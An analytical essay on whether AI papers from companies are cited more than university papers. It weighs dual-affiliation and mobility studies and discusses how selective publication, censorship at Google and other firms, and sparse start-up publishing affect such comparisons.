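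The raw gaps, though, compare papers with a company share above one half to papers with a share below it. When Yue uses that cutoff in the log model, the coefficient falls to 0.067, a gain of about 14% for the median paper. A dual-affiliated researcher's company papers are thus cited somewhat more than the same person's university papers, but the difference is far below 202%.

Yue also shows what happens to the log estimate as controls are added one after another.

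| Added control | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Year only | 0.179 |
| Researcher in each year | 0.109 |
| University | 0.157 |
| Co-authors | 0.125 |
| Company | 0.110 |
| Subject | 0.109 |
| Journal or conference | 0.057 |

Yue calls the main result robust to all of these controls, but the last one, for the conference, halves it, and the remaining 0.057 is no longer statistically significant. Its confidence interval runs from about −0.015 to 0.128, so the data are compatible with both no gain and the full original gain. Much of the gain is associated with where the papers appear. It could still be a real effect of working at a company, because if company resources help researchers get into better conferences, controlling for the conference removes part of that effect.

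### Four ideas and two employers

Yue explains the gain as a trade-off. A company restricts which projects a researcher pursues, but it supplies data, computing power and engineers that a university can't. In the model, a researcher has several ideas, each with a scientific value and a company value, and the employer's interests determine which idea the researcher pursues. Resources then multiply the scientific value of the finished paper by a factor R, which is 1 at a university and may be higher at a company.

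Take four invented ideas:

| Idea | Scientific value | Company value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 8 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 9 |
| D | 3 | 4 |

At a university the researcher picks A, which has the highest scientific value, and writes a paper worth 10. At a company the researcher picks C, which has the highest company value, and writes a paper worth 6 × R. The company paper is worth more only if R is above 1.67. If R is 1.5, the company paper is worth 9, so the added resources don't make up for the restriction.

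If A's company value is 10 instead of 2, the company also picks A, and the restriction doesn't lower the paper's value. With the same R of 1.5, the company's paper is worth 15 and the university's is worth 10. Across the two cases, the company papers average 12 and the university papers 10. The company's average is higher because of one excellent paper, while its other paper is worth slightly less than the university's.

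Yue derives four predictions from this model. Company papers should be better on average if resources are large enough, and companies with more resources should produce a larger gain. The advantage should be greater among the best papers than among middling ones, because the best company papers are mostly those where the two interests coincide. Company papers should also lean towards subjects the company cares about.

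Yue uses Geoffrey Hinton's work at Google as an example of interests coinciding. In 2015 Hinton and colleagues published a preprint on distillation, a way of transferring what a large model has learned to a smaller, cheaper one. Researchers at Cornell had developed the basic idea nearly a decade earlier, but the Google team could show that it worked on the company's speech and image data. Google had an obvious interest in models small enough for a phone, and the preprint had more than 14,000 citations by May 2023. A conference rejected the paper, so it would not count in Yue's own data, which exclude preprints.

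### The most-cited papers

The prediction about the best papers matters most for the citation gap, because earlier comparisons found that much of companies' citation lead comes from a few famous papers. Yue tests this prediction by checking whether a company share of 1 raises a paper's chance of exceeding a given citation level in the sample.

| Group | Usual chance | Added by full company share | Relative increase | Expected from a uniform shift |
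|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 1.2% | 0.8 points | 64% | 41% |
| Top 5% | 5.8% | 3.1 points | 54% | 32% |
| Top 10% | 11.3% | 3.4 points | 30% | 29% |
| Top 25% | 27.2% | 4.7 points | 17% | 20% |
| Top half | 52.4% | 5.9 points | 11% | 12% |

The relative increase is largest at the top, but some of that would happen even if company involvement moved every paper up by the same small amount on a bell-shaped scale. Few papers would cross a low threshold compared with the number already above it, while the small group above a high threshold would grow by a large fraction. The last column shows Yue's simulation of this, which gives an increase of 41% for the top 1%.

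Yue prints 22% for the top 5%. That must be a mistake, because the expected increase should rise steadily towards the top, and 22% is lower than the figure for the top 10%. The same bell curve gives about 32%, which is the figure in the table.

With that correction, the gain still looks greater than uniform in the top 1% and the top 5%, but not below the top 5%, though the uncertainty is large. The 95% confidence interval for the top 5% is about 30% to 78%, which only just includes the uniform shift, and the interval for the top 1% is 5% to 122%.

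A second test is less persuasive. Yue estimates the gain at different points of the distribution and finds coefficients that rise from 0.07 near the bottom to 0.10 at the median and 0.16 near the top. Much of this rise comes from adding 1 before taking logarithms. If every paper gained 20%, the log measure would increase by 0.05 for a paper at the sample's lower quartile, 0.10 at the median and 0.14 at the upper quartile.

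Simple counts are consistent with the first test. Papers with a company share above one half make up 19.8% of the sample but 42% of the 100 papers with the highest FWCI. These counts have no controls, so any remaining selection among the researchers affects them.

### Larger companies and company readers

Yue measures a company's resources by the number of papers it published in the same year, splitting credit for joint papers. The log coefficient is 0.144 on average and rises by 0.200 for each standard deviation increase in company output. Google's coefficient is around 0.30, but more than 20 companies contribute to the positive result, including Tencent, Baidu and SenseTime. Industrial firms such as Siemens and Raytheon BBN mostly don't contribute to it.

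This fits the third prediction, though the number of papers a company publishes is a poor measure of its computing power or data. Companies that publish a lot are also famous and have many employees who read and cite one another, so the same result would appear if the larger companies' advantage came from name recognition.

Yue's breakdown of the citing papers gives some support to that worry. Over all years, a company share of 1 goes with about 10.9 extra citations per paper, of which 4.1 come from company-linked papers. These papers account for 8% of all citations in the sample but 38% of the extra ones. Papers with little or no company involvement also cite the work more, but the proportional increase is much smaller. The breakdown doesn't separate a company's citations to its own work from citations by other companies.

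Outside AI, Yue compares 2.24 million papers in leading journals and conferences from 2008 to 2017, without controls. As in AI, company papers are cited more in medicine, biochemistry and pharmaceuticals, but they are cited less in physics, chemistry and earth science. This weakens Färber and Tampakis's suggestion, based on electrical engineering, that AI is unique in this respect. The comparison doesn't identify the cause, since selection could operate in medicine too.

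### What researchers study for a company

The clearest result in Yue's study is about subject. A full company share raises the chance that a paper appears in a computer science venue by 6.8 percentage points, from a usual 74%. It lowers the chance of a medical venue by 2.6 points and of a biochemistry venue by 2.3 points. Because papers in these two fields are rare (medicine accounts for only about 5% of the sample), these are relative falls of 53% for medicine and 74% for biochemistry. The relative fall for physics is about 10%.

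Company papers also appear more often under arts and humanities, which sounds odd. Scopus files many language-technology venues there.

Scopus assigns subjects by journal or conference, so Yue repeats the test with a system that classifies each paper and finds a difference in the same direction. Comparisons between groups of papers had shown that company papers were less likely to be about medicine. Yue finds the same tendency among papers by the same person in the same year.

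That doesn't show that the company made anyone give up medicine. Someone with two posts may do medical work at the university because the hospital is next door, and language work at the company because the data are there. If so, the company papers contain less medicine even though the researcher does as much medical work as before. To find out, one would need to compare a researcher's output before and after they took the company post.

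Yue concludes from this result that a national computing programme open to all AI researchers might replace money companies would have spent anyway, so governments should favour projects that combine AI with subjects companies neglect, such as medicine, physics and earth science. This advice is reasonable even if the researchers are only dividing their projects between two employers, because a project without a company sponsor still needs computing power. The argument that general funding would replace company money is weaker, since Yue doesn't study public funding.

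### Which idea goes to which employer

The term for each researcher in each year removes differences between people but not between their ideas. Yue admits that a dual-affiliated researcher may choose which ideas to take to which employer, and that this could create a gap between company and university papers. Suppose a researcher has two ideas that would score 10 and 6 at a university, and takes the better one to a company whose resources add 10%. The company paper scores 11 and the university paper 6. Of the 5-point gap, 1 point comes from the company's resources and 4 from the choice of idea.

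Yue replies that researchers would have no reason to take their better ideas to a company unless the company improved them, so a positive gap implies that the company's resources help. This reasoning concerns the sign of the effect, not its size. In the example, the company does add 10%, but most of the gap still comes from selection.

The reply also leaves out that companies choose which of a professor's projects to join. In the years Yue covers, they wanted work on deep learning, which was becoming the most-cited part of the field. A company could collect highly cited papers by joining projects on popular topics without improving any of them. Yue's control for subject is too coarse to rule this out, because it groups deep learning with older methods under computer science.

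Yue runs two checks. The first controls for the co-authors' experience, since access to good colleagues is an obvious reason to take an idea to one place or the other, and it lowers the coefficient only from 0.157 to 0.125. The second keeps only papers written with earlier collaborators, on the theory that a lasting partnership is less likely to have formed around a single promising idea. The coefficient is 0.108 when at least one co-author is an earlier collaborator, 0.080 when at least half are, and a statistically insignificant 0.060 when all of them are. Yue concludes that the results hold up, but we would also expect this steady decline if matching explained part of the gain. The samples also shrink, which makes it hard to tell which interpretation is right.

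Selective publication is the second limit. If a company releases only its best work, its published papers will make its research look better than it is. Yue thinks companies suppress papers that threaten their commercial interests, not papers of low scientific quality, and so doubts that selective publication explains the gain. But Jurowetzki and colleagues suggest that industry researchers write up their work only when they expect the impact to justify the effort, which would filter papers by quality even if managers blocked none.

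The two posts can also affect each other. Yue notes that a researcher may bring ideas from the company to the university team, which would improve the university papers and make the measured gap too small. But a professor who spends half the week at a company has less time for students, and if the university papers suffer, the measured gap becomes too large.

Yue accepts that the estimate is a conditional correlation, not a treatment effect, but describes a direct positive effect in the draft's abstract. The sample also limits how widely the result applies. Half of the researchers had published their first paper by 2002, and half had a paper with at least 107 citations within five years. Unlike new graduates hired by companies, researchers this established can negotiate to keep their university post and their freedom there, and companies seek them out because their interests already fit.

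### Researchers who leave the university

Most people who go to industry take one job and give up the other. To estimate what this does to their influence, Jurowetzki and colleagues paired movers with academics who had similar records but stayed. A stayer has no moving date, so they assigned each one a pseudo-transition date, which gives both groups a before and an after. The effect is then:

(mover after − mover before) − (stayer after − stayer before)

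If a mover's citation rank rises from 0.70 to 0.78 while the matched stayer's rises from 0.70 to 0.73, the estimated effect of moving is 0.08 − 0.03 = 0.05. The stayer's rise estimates how much the mover's rank would have risen without the move. This works only if the two ranks would have risen equally had the mover stayed, which matching on past records makes more likely but does not guarantee.

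The outcome is a researcher's citation rank in each year. On average, moving raised it by 0.050, or about five percentile points if the rank runs from 0 to 1, as the size of the coefficients suggests. In a model that lets the effect change over time, the gain starts at 0.080 and falls by 0.007 a year, so it is 0.045 after five years and reaches zero after a little over eleven.

The two models are consistent, since the straight line passes through 0.050 a little more than four years after the move. The end point of eleven years is less certain. Moves to industry became more common during the 2010s, so Jurowetzki and colleagues can have followed few people for a full decade, and the figure is mainly a projection of the early decline.

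*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* reports that researchers' work tends to become less novel and have less impact after they move to companies. It may show a loss where earlier work found a fading gain because it followed researchers for longer or measured impact differently. The fall in novelty agrees with the finding by Liang and colleagues that company papers combine more conventional sources than academic papers do.

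Part of any decline in citations after a move may have nothing to do with companies. Miserocchi and colleagues found that firms recruit people soon after a success, and successes are hard to repeat. If a researcher's papers usually get 20 citations and a company makes an offer after one gets 200, the next papers will probably get about 20 again, whether or not the researcher accepts. Matching movers with researchers who stayed in universities helps if those who stayed had a similar success at about the same time. If they only had similar career averages, the comparison will make moving look worse than it is.

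### Two posts or one

Yue finds a gain, while the studies of movers find a gain that fades or reverses. These findings can all be right because the researchers' situations differ. A researcher with two posts can take to the company only the ideas that suit it and keep the others at the university. In the four-idea example with an R of 1.5, this researcher publishes idea A at the university, worth 10, and idea C at the company, worth 9. Someone who has left the university can publish C but has to drop A or wait for the employer to become interested in it. Yue's comparison cannot count the papers that a mover never writes.

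The difference in measures has an effect in the same direction. Yue counts citations per paper, while a researcher's yearly rank can fall because they publish less. Suppose a professor writes ten papers a year with 20 citations each, then moves and writes four a year with 30 each. Citations per paper rise by 50%, but the yearly total falls from 200 to 120. Miserocchi and colleagues find that researchers who move to top firms publish fewer papers afterwards, so the difference in measures is probably part of the explanation.

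The per-paper figure is more useful for explaining why company papers are cited more, while the yearly figure better reflects what science gains or loses when a researcher leaves a university. Neither includes work that the company uses internally, which may be valuable but attracts no citations.

The remaining difference between the two studies is timescale. Jurowetzki and colleagues follow people for years after a move, while Yue compares papers from the same year. In principle, Yue's method could also detect a fading gain by comparing a researcher's first years in two posts with later ones, but the median researcher in the sample has only one year with two posts.

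## What companies choose to publish

Every comparison so far covers only released papers. If companies and universities release different parts of their work, their papers will differ even when their research is the same. Selective publication, a company's choice of which finished work to release and where, can affect the citation gap, the range of topics and the values that papers state. There is good evidence that Google edited and blocked papers in 2020. The evidence for later years comes mostly from anonymous staff, and nobody has measured how much selective publication changes the averages.

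### Two equal sets of projects

Suppose a company and a university each finish the same ten projects. Six are about new methods and would receive 100, 60, 30, 10, 6 and 4 citations if published. Four are about harms and would receive 50, 30, 8 and 2. The university publishes all ten, so 40% of its papers are about harms and its average paper receives 30 citations. The company's percentage and average depend on which projects it doesn't publish.

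| What the company holds back | Papers released | Mean citations | Share about harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 30 | 40% |
| Projects that would get fewer than 10 citations | 6 | 47 | 33% |
| All work on harms | 6 | 35 | 0% |
| Its most-cited method | 9 | 22 | 44% |
| All of the above | 3 | 33 | 0% |

Leaving out the weak projects raises the company's mean citation count by more than half, although its research is no better than the university's. Leaving out the work on harms makes its research look narrower, and keeping its best method secret lowers the mean. A company that does all three publishes only three of its ten projects and has a mean of 33, close to the university's 30. A small citation gap therefore doesn't show that a company publishes most of its work.

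A company can also publish a paper on harms after removing the passages that describe them. This might not change a count of papers by topic, but a count of stated values, like the one by Birhane and colleagues, would include fewer mentions of harm.

It takes little withheld work to produce the typical company lead in citations. Liang and colleagues found that industry papers had about 20% more citations than academic ones after controls, which is a difference of 0.184 in the logarithm. If the logarithms follow a bell curve, holding back weak work raises their average by:

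r × s × φ(z) / (1 − p)

Here p is the share of papers held back, z is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, and φ(z) is the height of the curve at that point. The spread s is about 1.2 in Liang and colleagues' model, and r is the correlation between the company's forecast of a paper's citations and the actual number.

If a company could forecast citations perfectly (r = 1), holding back the 7.5% of its papers that would be cited least would give it the whole 20% lead over a university that published everything. Nobody can forecast citations that well, and with r = 0.3 the company would have to hold back about 31% for the same lead.

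Large gaps in means are much harder to produce by holding back weaker papers. Färber and Tampakis found that the company mean at five AI conferences was 3.3 times the academic one. To produce that gap, a company that could perfectly forecast how each paper would do, and whose papers had the same spread as academic ones, would have to hold back about four papers in five.

### Universities hold back work too

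University researchers also leave work unpublished, especially null results (experiments that find no effect). Selective publishing therefore skews the comparison only when companies and universities select differently. If both sides in the example dropped their weak projects, both would average 47 citations and the gap would disappear.

Companies probably publish less of their weak work than universities do. Doctoral students need papers to graduate and find jobs, while company researchers get paid whether or not they write up a minor result. That fits Jurowetzki and colleagues' finding that company researchers publish the fewest papers per year, although they may just spend more time on products.

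Yue thinks companies suppress work for commercial reasons, not because of low scientific quality. This implies that suppression has little effect on average citations per paper, since the suppressed papers would have been cited about as often as the rest.

But commercial reasons can also track quality in the opposite direction, since a company has most to lose by publishing its best method.

### Sensitive topics at Google

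Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020), a reprinted Reuters investigation, draws on internal documents and interviews with staff. According to three employees, Google introduced the new review in June 2020. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing certain subjects. These included face analysis, bias in Google's own services, China, the oil industry, systems that recommend content, and classifying people by race, gender or political affiliation. The review was in addition to Google's existing check for trade secrets.

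In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. One of the papers was about recommendation systems like YouTube's. A senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they shouldn't hide from the real challenges. Their draft included concerns about disinformation, unfair results and political polarization. In the published version, they wrote that such systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content, and they removed every mention of Google's products.

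The draft had listed unfairness as a risk, but an annotator would record fairness as a merit in the published paper. The published version also left out credit to Google researchers, and Reuters could not determine why. A study that relies on listed affiliations would miss Google's involvement in such a paper.

The other two edits were smaller. Researchers softened a remark about mistakes by Google Translate in a paper on understanding foreign languages after company reviewers intervened. Another paper, which showed that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text, lost a discussion of the legal risks but kept the finding. These edits would not change topic counts.

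Google declined to comment on the investigation. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google AI, had said that its researchers published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year, out of more than 1,000 projects. So Google did let its staff publish on the subject. But Margaret Mitchell, a senior scientist there, said the company's interference was approaching "a serious problem of censorship".

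### The dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper

Timnit Gebru led Google's ethical AI team with Mitchell. In autumn 2020, Gebru, several Google colleagues and outside academics submitted the paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* to a conference. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarises a draft, which described four risks of large language models: their energy use and cost, training data too large for anyone to check, research effort diverted from better approaches, and text fluent enough to deceive people. Google's search engine relied on such a model.

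Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* prints emails from Dean and Gebru. Dean wrote that the authors gave Google a day's notice instead of the required two weeks and submitted the paper without waiting for feedback. He said a review team then found that it fell short of Google's standard because it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru threatened to leave unless Google told her who had reviewed the paper and exactly what they had said. Dean said Google accepted this as a resignation.

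Gebru wrote that more than 30 researchers had received the paper for comment, and that public relations and policy staff had known about the project before the writing began. Two months later, a senior manager called a meeting at a few hours' notice and ordered the authors to withdraw the paper. Gebru could hear the objections only when a manager read them aloud from a confidential document, and a detailed written reply got no response. Gebru says that Google fired her.

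Other evidence weakens Google's stated reasons. Vice's *Google's Firing of an Ethics Researcher Shows the Limits* reports that 41% of Google's internal reviews took place after the deadline, according to data from a staff group campaigning for Gebru, suggesting that late reviews were common. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. The draft had 128 references and did mention work on smaller and less biased models, though the authors argued that such efforts weren't enough. This evidence doesn't prove that managers wanted to suppress criticism, and Reuters could not establish whether the paper went through the sensitive topics review.

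Dean wrote that Google wanted its review to rival peer-reviewed journals in rigour. Google's refusal to name its reviewers was not unusual, since journals also keep reviewers anonymous. But journals send authors the written reviews, and authors can submit a rejected paper to another journal. If an employer rejects a paper, the author can't publish it anywhere without risking their job.

Emily Bender, a University of Washington professor and co-author of the paper, feared a "chilling effect" on research into AI ethics. Such an effect would be hard to detect because researchers who avoid a subject don't produce the drafts and emails that a blocked paper leaves behind. Quartz notes that companies can often pay researchers enough to accept limits on publishing.

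### Tighter rules after ChatGPT

For about a decade, technology companies attracted academics partly by promising that they could keep publishing. According to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*, the release of ChatGPT prompted leading AI companies to ask staff to keep their achievements secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers.

The most detailed account of newer rules concerns Google DeepMind. In April 2025, the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that the lab had made it harder to publish research. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) mentions stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, and Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* also reports a six-month embargo on papers the company considers strategic. One current researcher said they could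 not imagine DeepMind releasing Google's 2017 transformer paper for general use now.

According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers also said that DeepMind had held back both results in which Google's models did badly and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

These rules could lower DeepMind's citation averages. Cao and Li found that later work on BERT received fewer citations, and a six-month embargo gives competitors time to publish similar ideas first. If the embargo covers the best methods, the company's most influential papers would appear late or not at all. Hiding poor results makes the models look better but may not change citations much.

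The complaints at OpenAI concern economics. WIRED reported in December 2025 that the company had become hesitant to publish research on the negative effects of AI, citing four people close to the situation. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* gives the example of data on jobs that AI might replace. Economics researcher Tom Cunningham left in September 2025, writing in a farewell message that the team risked becoming a "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. At least one other team member also left. OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope, according to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025).

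The two accounts are more credible because they come from different companies and resemble the documented edits at Google. Still, people who quit over a dispute may have an overly negative view of it, and outsiders can't inspect the unpublished studies. The practices they describe can't explain the citation gaps found so far, because the research on those gaps mostly covers papers published by 2022, but they will affect comparisons of newer papers.

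### Start-ups that hardly publish

Some companies barely publish. In July 2026, John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who studies how science works, and his colleagues posted a preprint on all 317 AI "unicorns" (private companies valued at more than $1 billion) that existed between 1998 and 2025. Ioannidis had been among the first to point out that Theranos, a blood-testing start-up later exposed as a fraud, had no peer-reviewed research.

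*超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report, summarizes a study of research papers from AI startups. The researchers counted journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints whose first or corresponding author worked for one of the companies, and found 2,077. More than half of the companies had published none. The top 5%, about 16 companies, received over 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received almost 40%. Only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had led five or more papers.

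Together, the start-ups wrote about one in a thousand of the AI papers published in 2025. This isn't the whole industry's share, because the study excludes publicly listed companies such as Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet. It also excludes papers that academics led with company co-authors, which may be numerous. Most of OpenAI's staff aren't researchers, and the study credits only one or two people for a large team's paper.

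Start-ups in other fields also publish little. Healthcare Dive describes an earlier Stanford study of 47 highly valued health start-ups, in which 10 of the 18 still-private companies and 12 of the 29 others had no highly cited medical papers. AI start-ups look worse, because more than half of them had led no papers at all.

Other researchers told reporters why the results did not surprise them. Nur Ahmed, now at the University of Arkansas, said that drug companies can protect published discoveries with patents, while AI companies gain little from disclosing theirs. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta called the transformer paper a cautionary tale, because Google patented parts of the technology but nobody pays Google for it.

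Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, said that start-ups move too fast for peer review, which can take months or years. They publish their findings in blog posts and technical reports, which the study didn't track. He cares most about whether a company releases enough code, data or model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) for others to check the results and build on them.

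Ghosh's test is better than counting papers, but it doesn't clearly favour the companies. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports on a study that found AI companies withholding key information. A blog post with test scores but no model or data would fail Ghosh's test, as would publishing nothing.

Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, raised the separate concern that AI research can speed up the development of models that cause serious social and safety problems, whether or not companies publish it. On that view, more publishing by start-ups would not by itself make AI safer.

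### Fewer company papers at conferences

Established companies may also be moving away from conferences. The share of papers at ten leading conferences that acknowledged company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* suggests that the pandemic and cost cutting sped up a move to cheaper and quicker outlets. It raises concerns that publishing outside conferences will lead to fewer corrections and retractions, and that conferences will lose company sponsorship.

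The fall in the share of company-funded papers from 11% to 9% is weak evidence that companies are leaving. If the conferences accepted over 22% more papers in 2022 than in 2020, the number of company-funded papers grew even as their share fell. The figures also miss papers whose authors work for a company but name no funder. The fall could reflect fewer company grants to universities rather than a change in what companies do with their own work.

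Conference samples probably understate companies' lead in citations because they leave out model reports published elsewhere, and reports on famous models attract many citations.

Companies were announcing results ahead of formal papers well before ChatGPT. In November 2020, DeepMind announced in a press release that its AlphaFold model had solved the 50-year-old biology problem of predicting protein shapes. Quartz reports that academics objected because there was no peer-reviewed paper, although the model had done extremely well in an independent competition. DeepMind promised that a formal paper would follow. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute pointed out that peer review often uncovers errors, which researchers then correct.

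### Manuscripts by the hundred

*Fields Medallist Says OpenAI's 700 AI-Generated Maths Papers Have 'Annihilated' His Research* (International Business Times UK, October 2026) reported that OpenAI had released about 700 AI-generated mathematics papers en masse. That is about a third as many as Ioannidis and colleagues found for all 317 start-ups over 28 years. Anyone counting papers would now see a sudden rise in OpenAI's output and a shift towards mathematics, caused by its decision to release so many at once.

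Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won the Fields Medal in mathematics, warned that the release could disrupt research and discourage young scholars. A company with enough computing power can do harm by publishing a great deal at once, though critics usually complain that companies publish too little.
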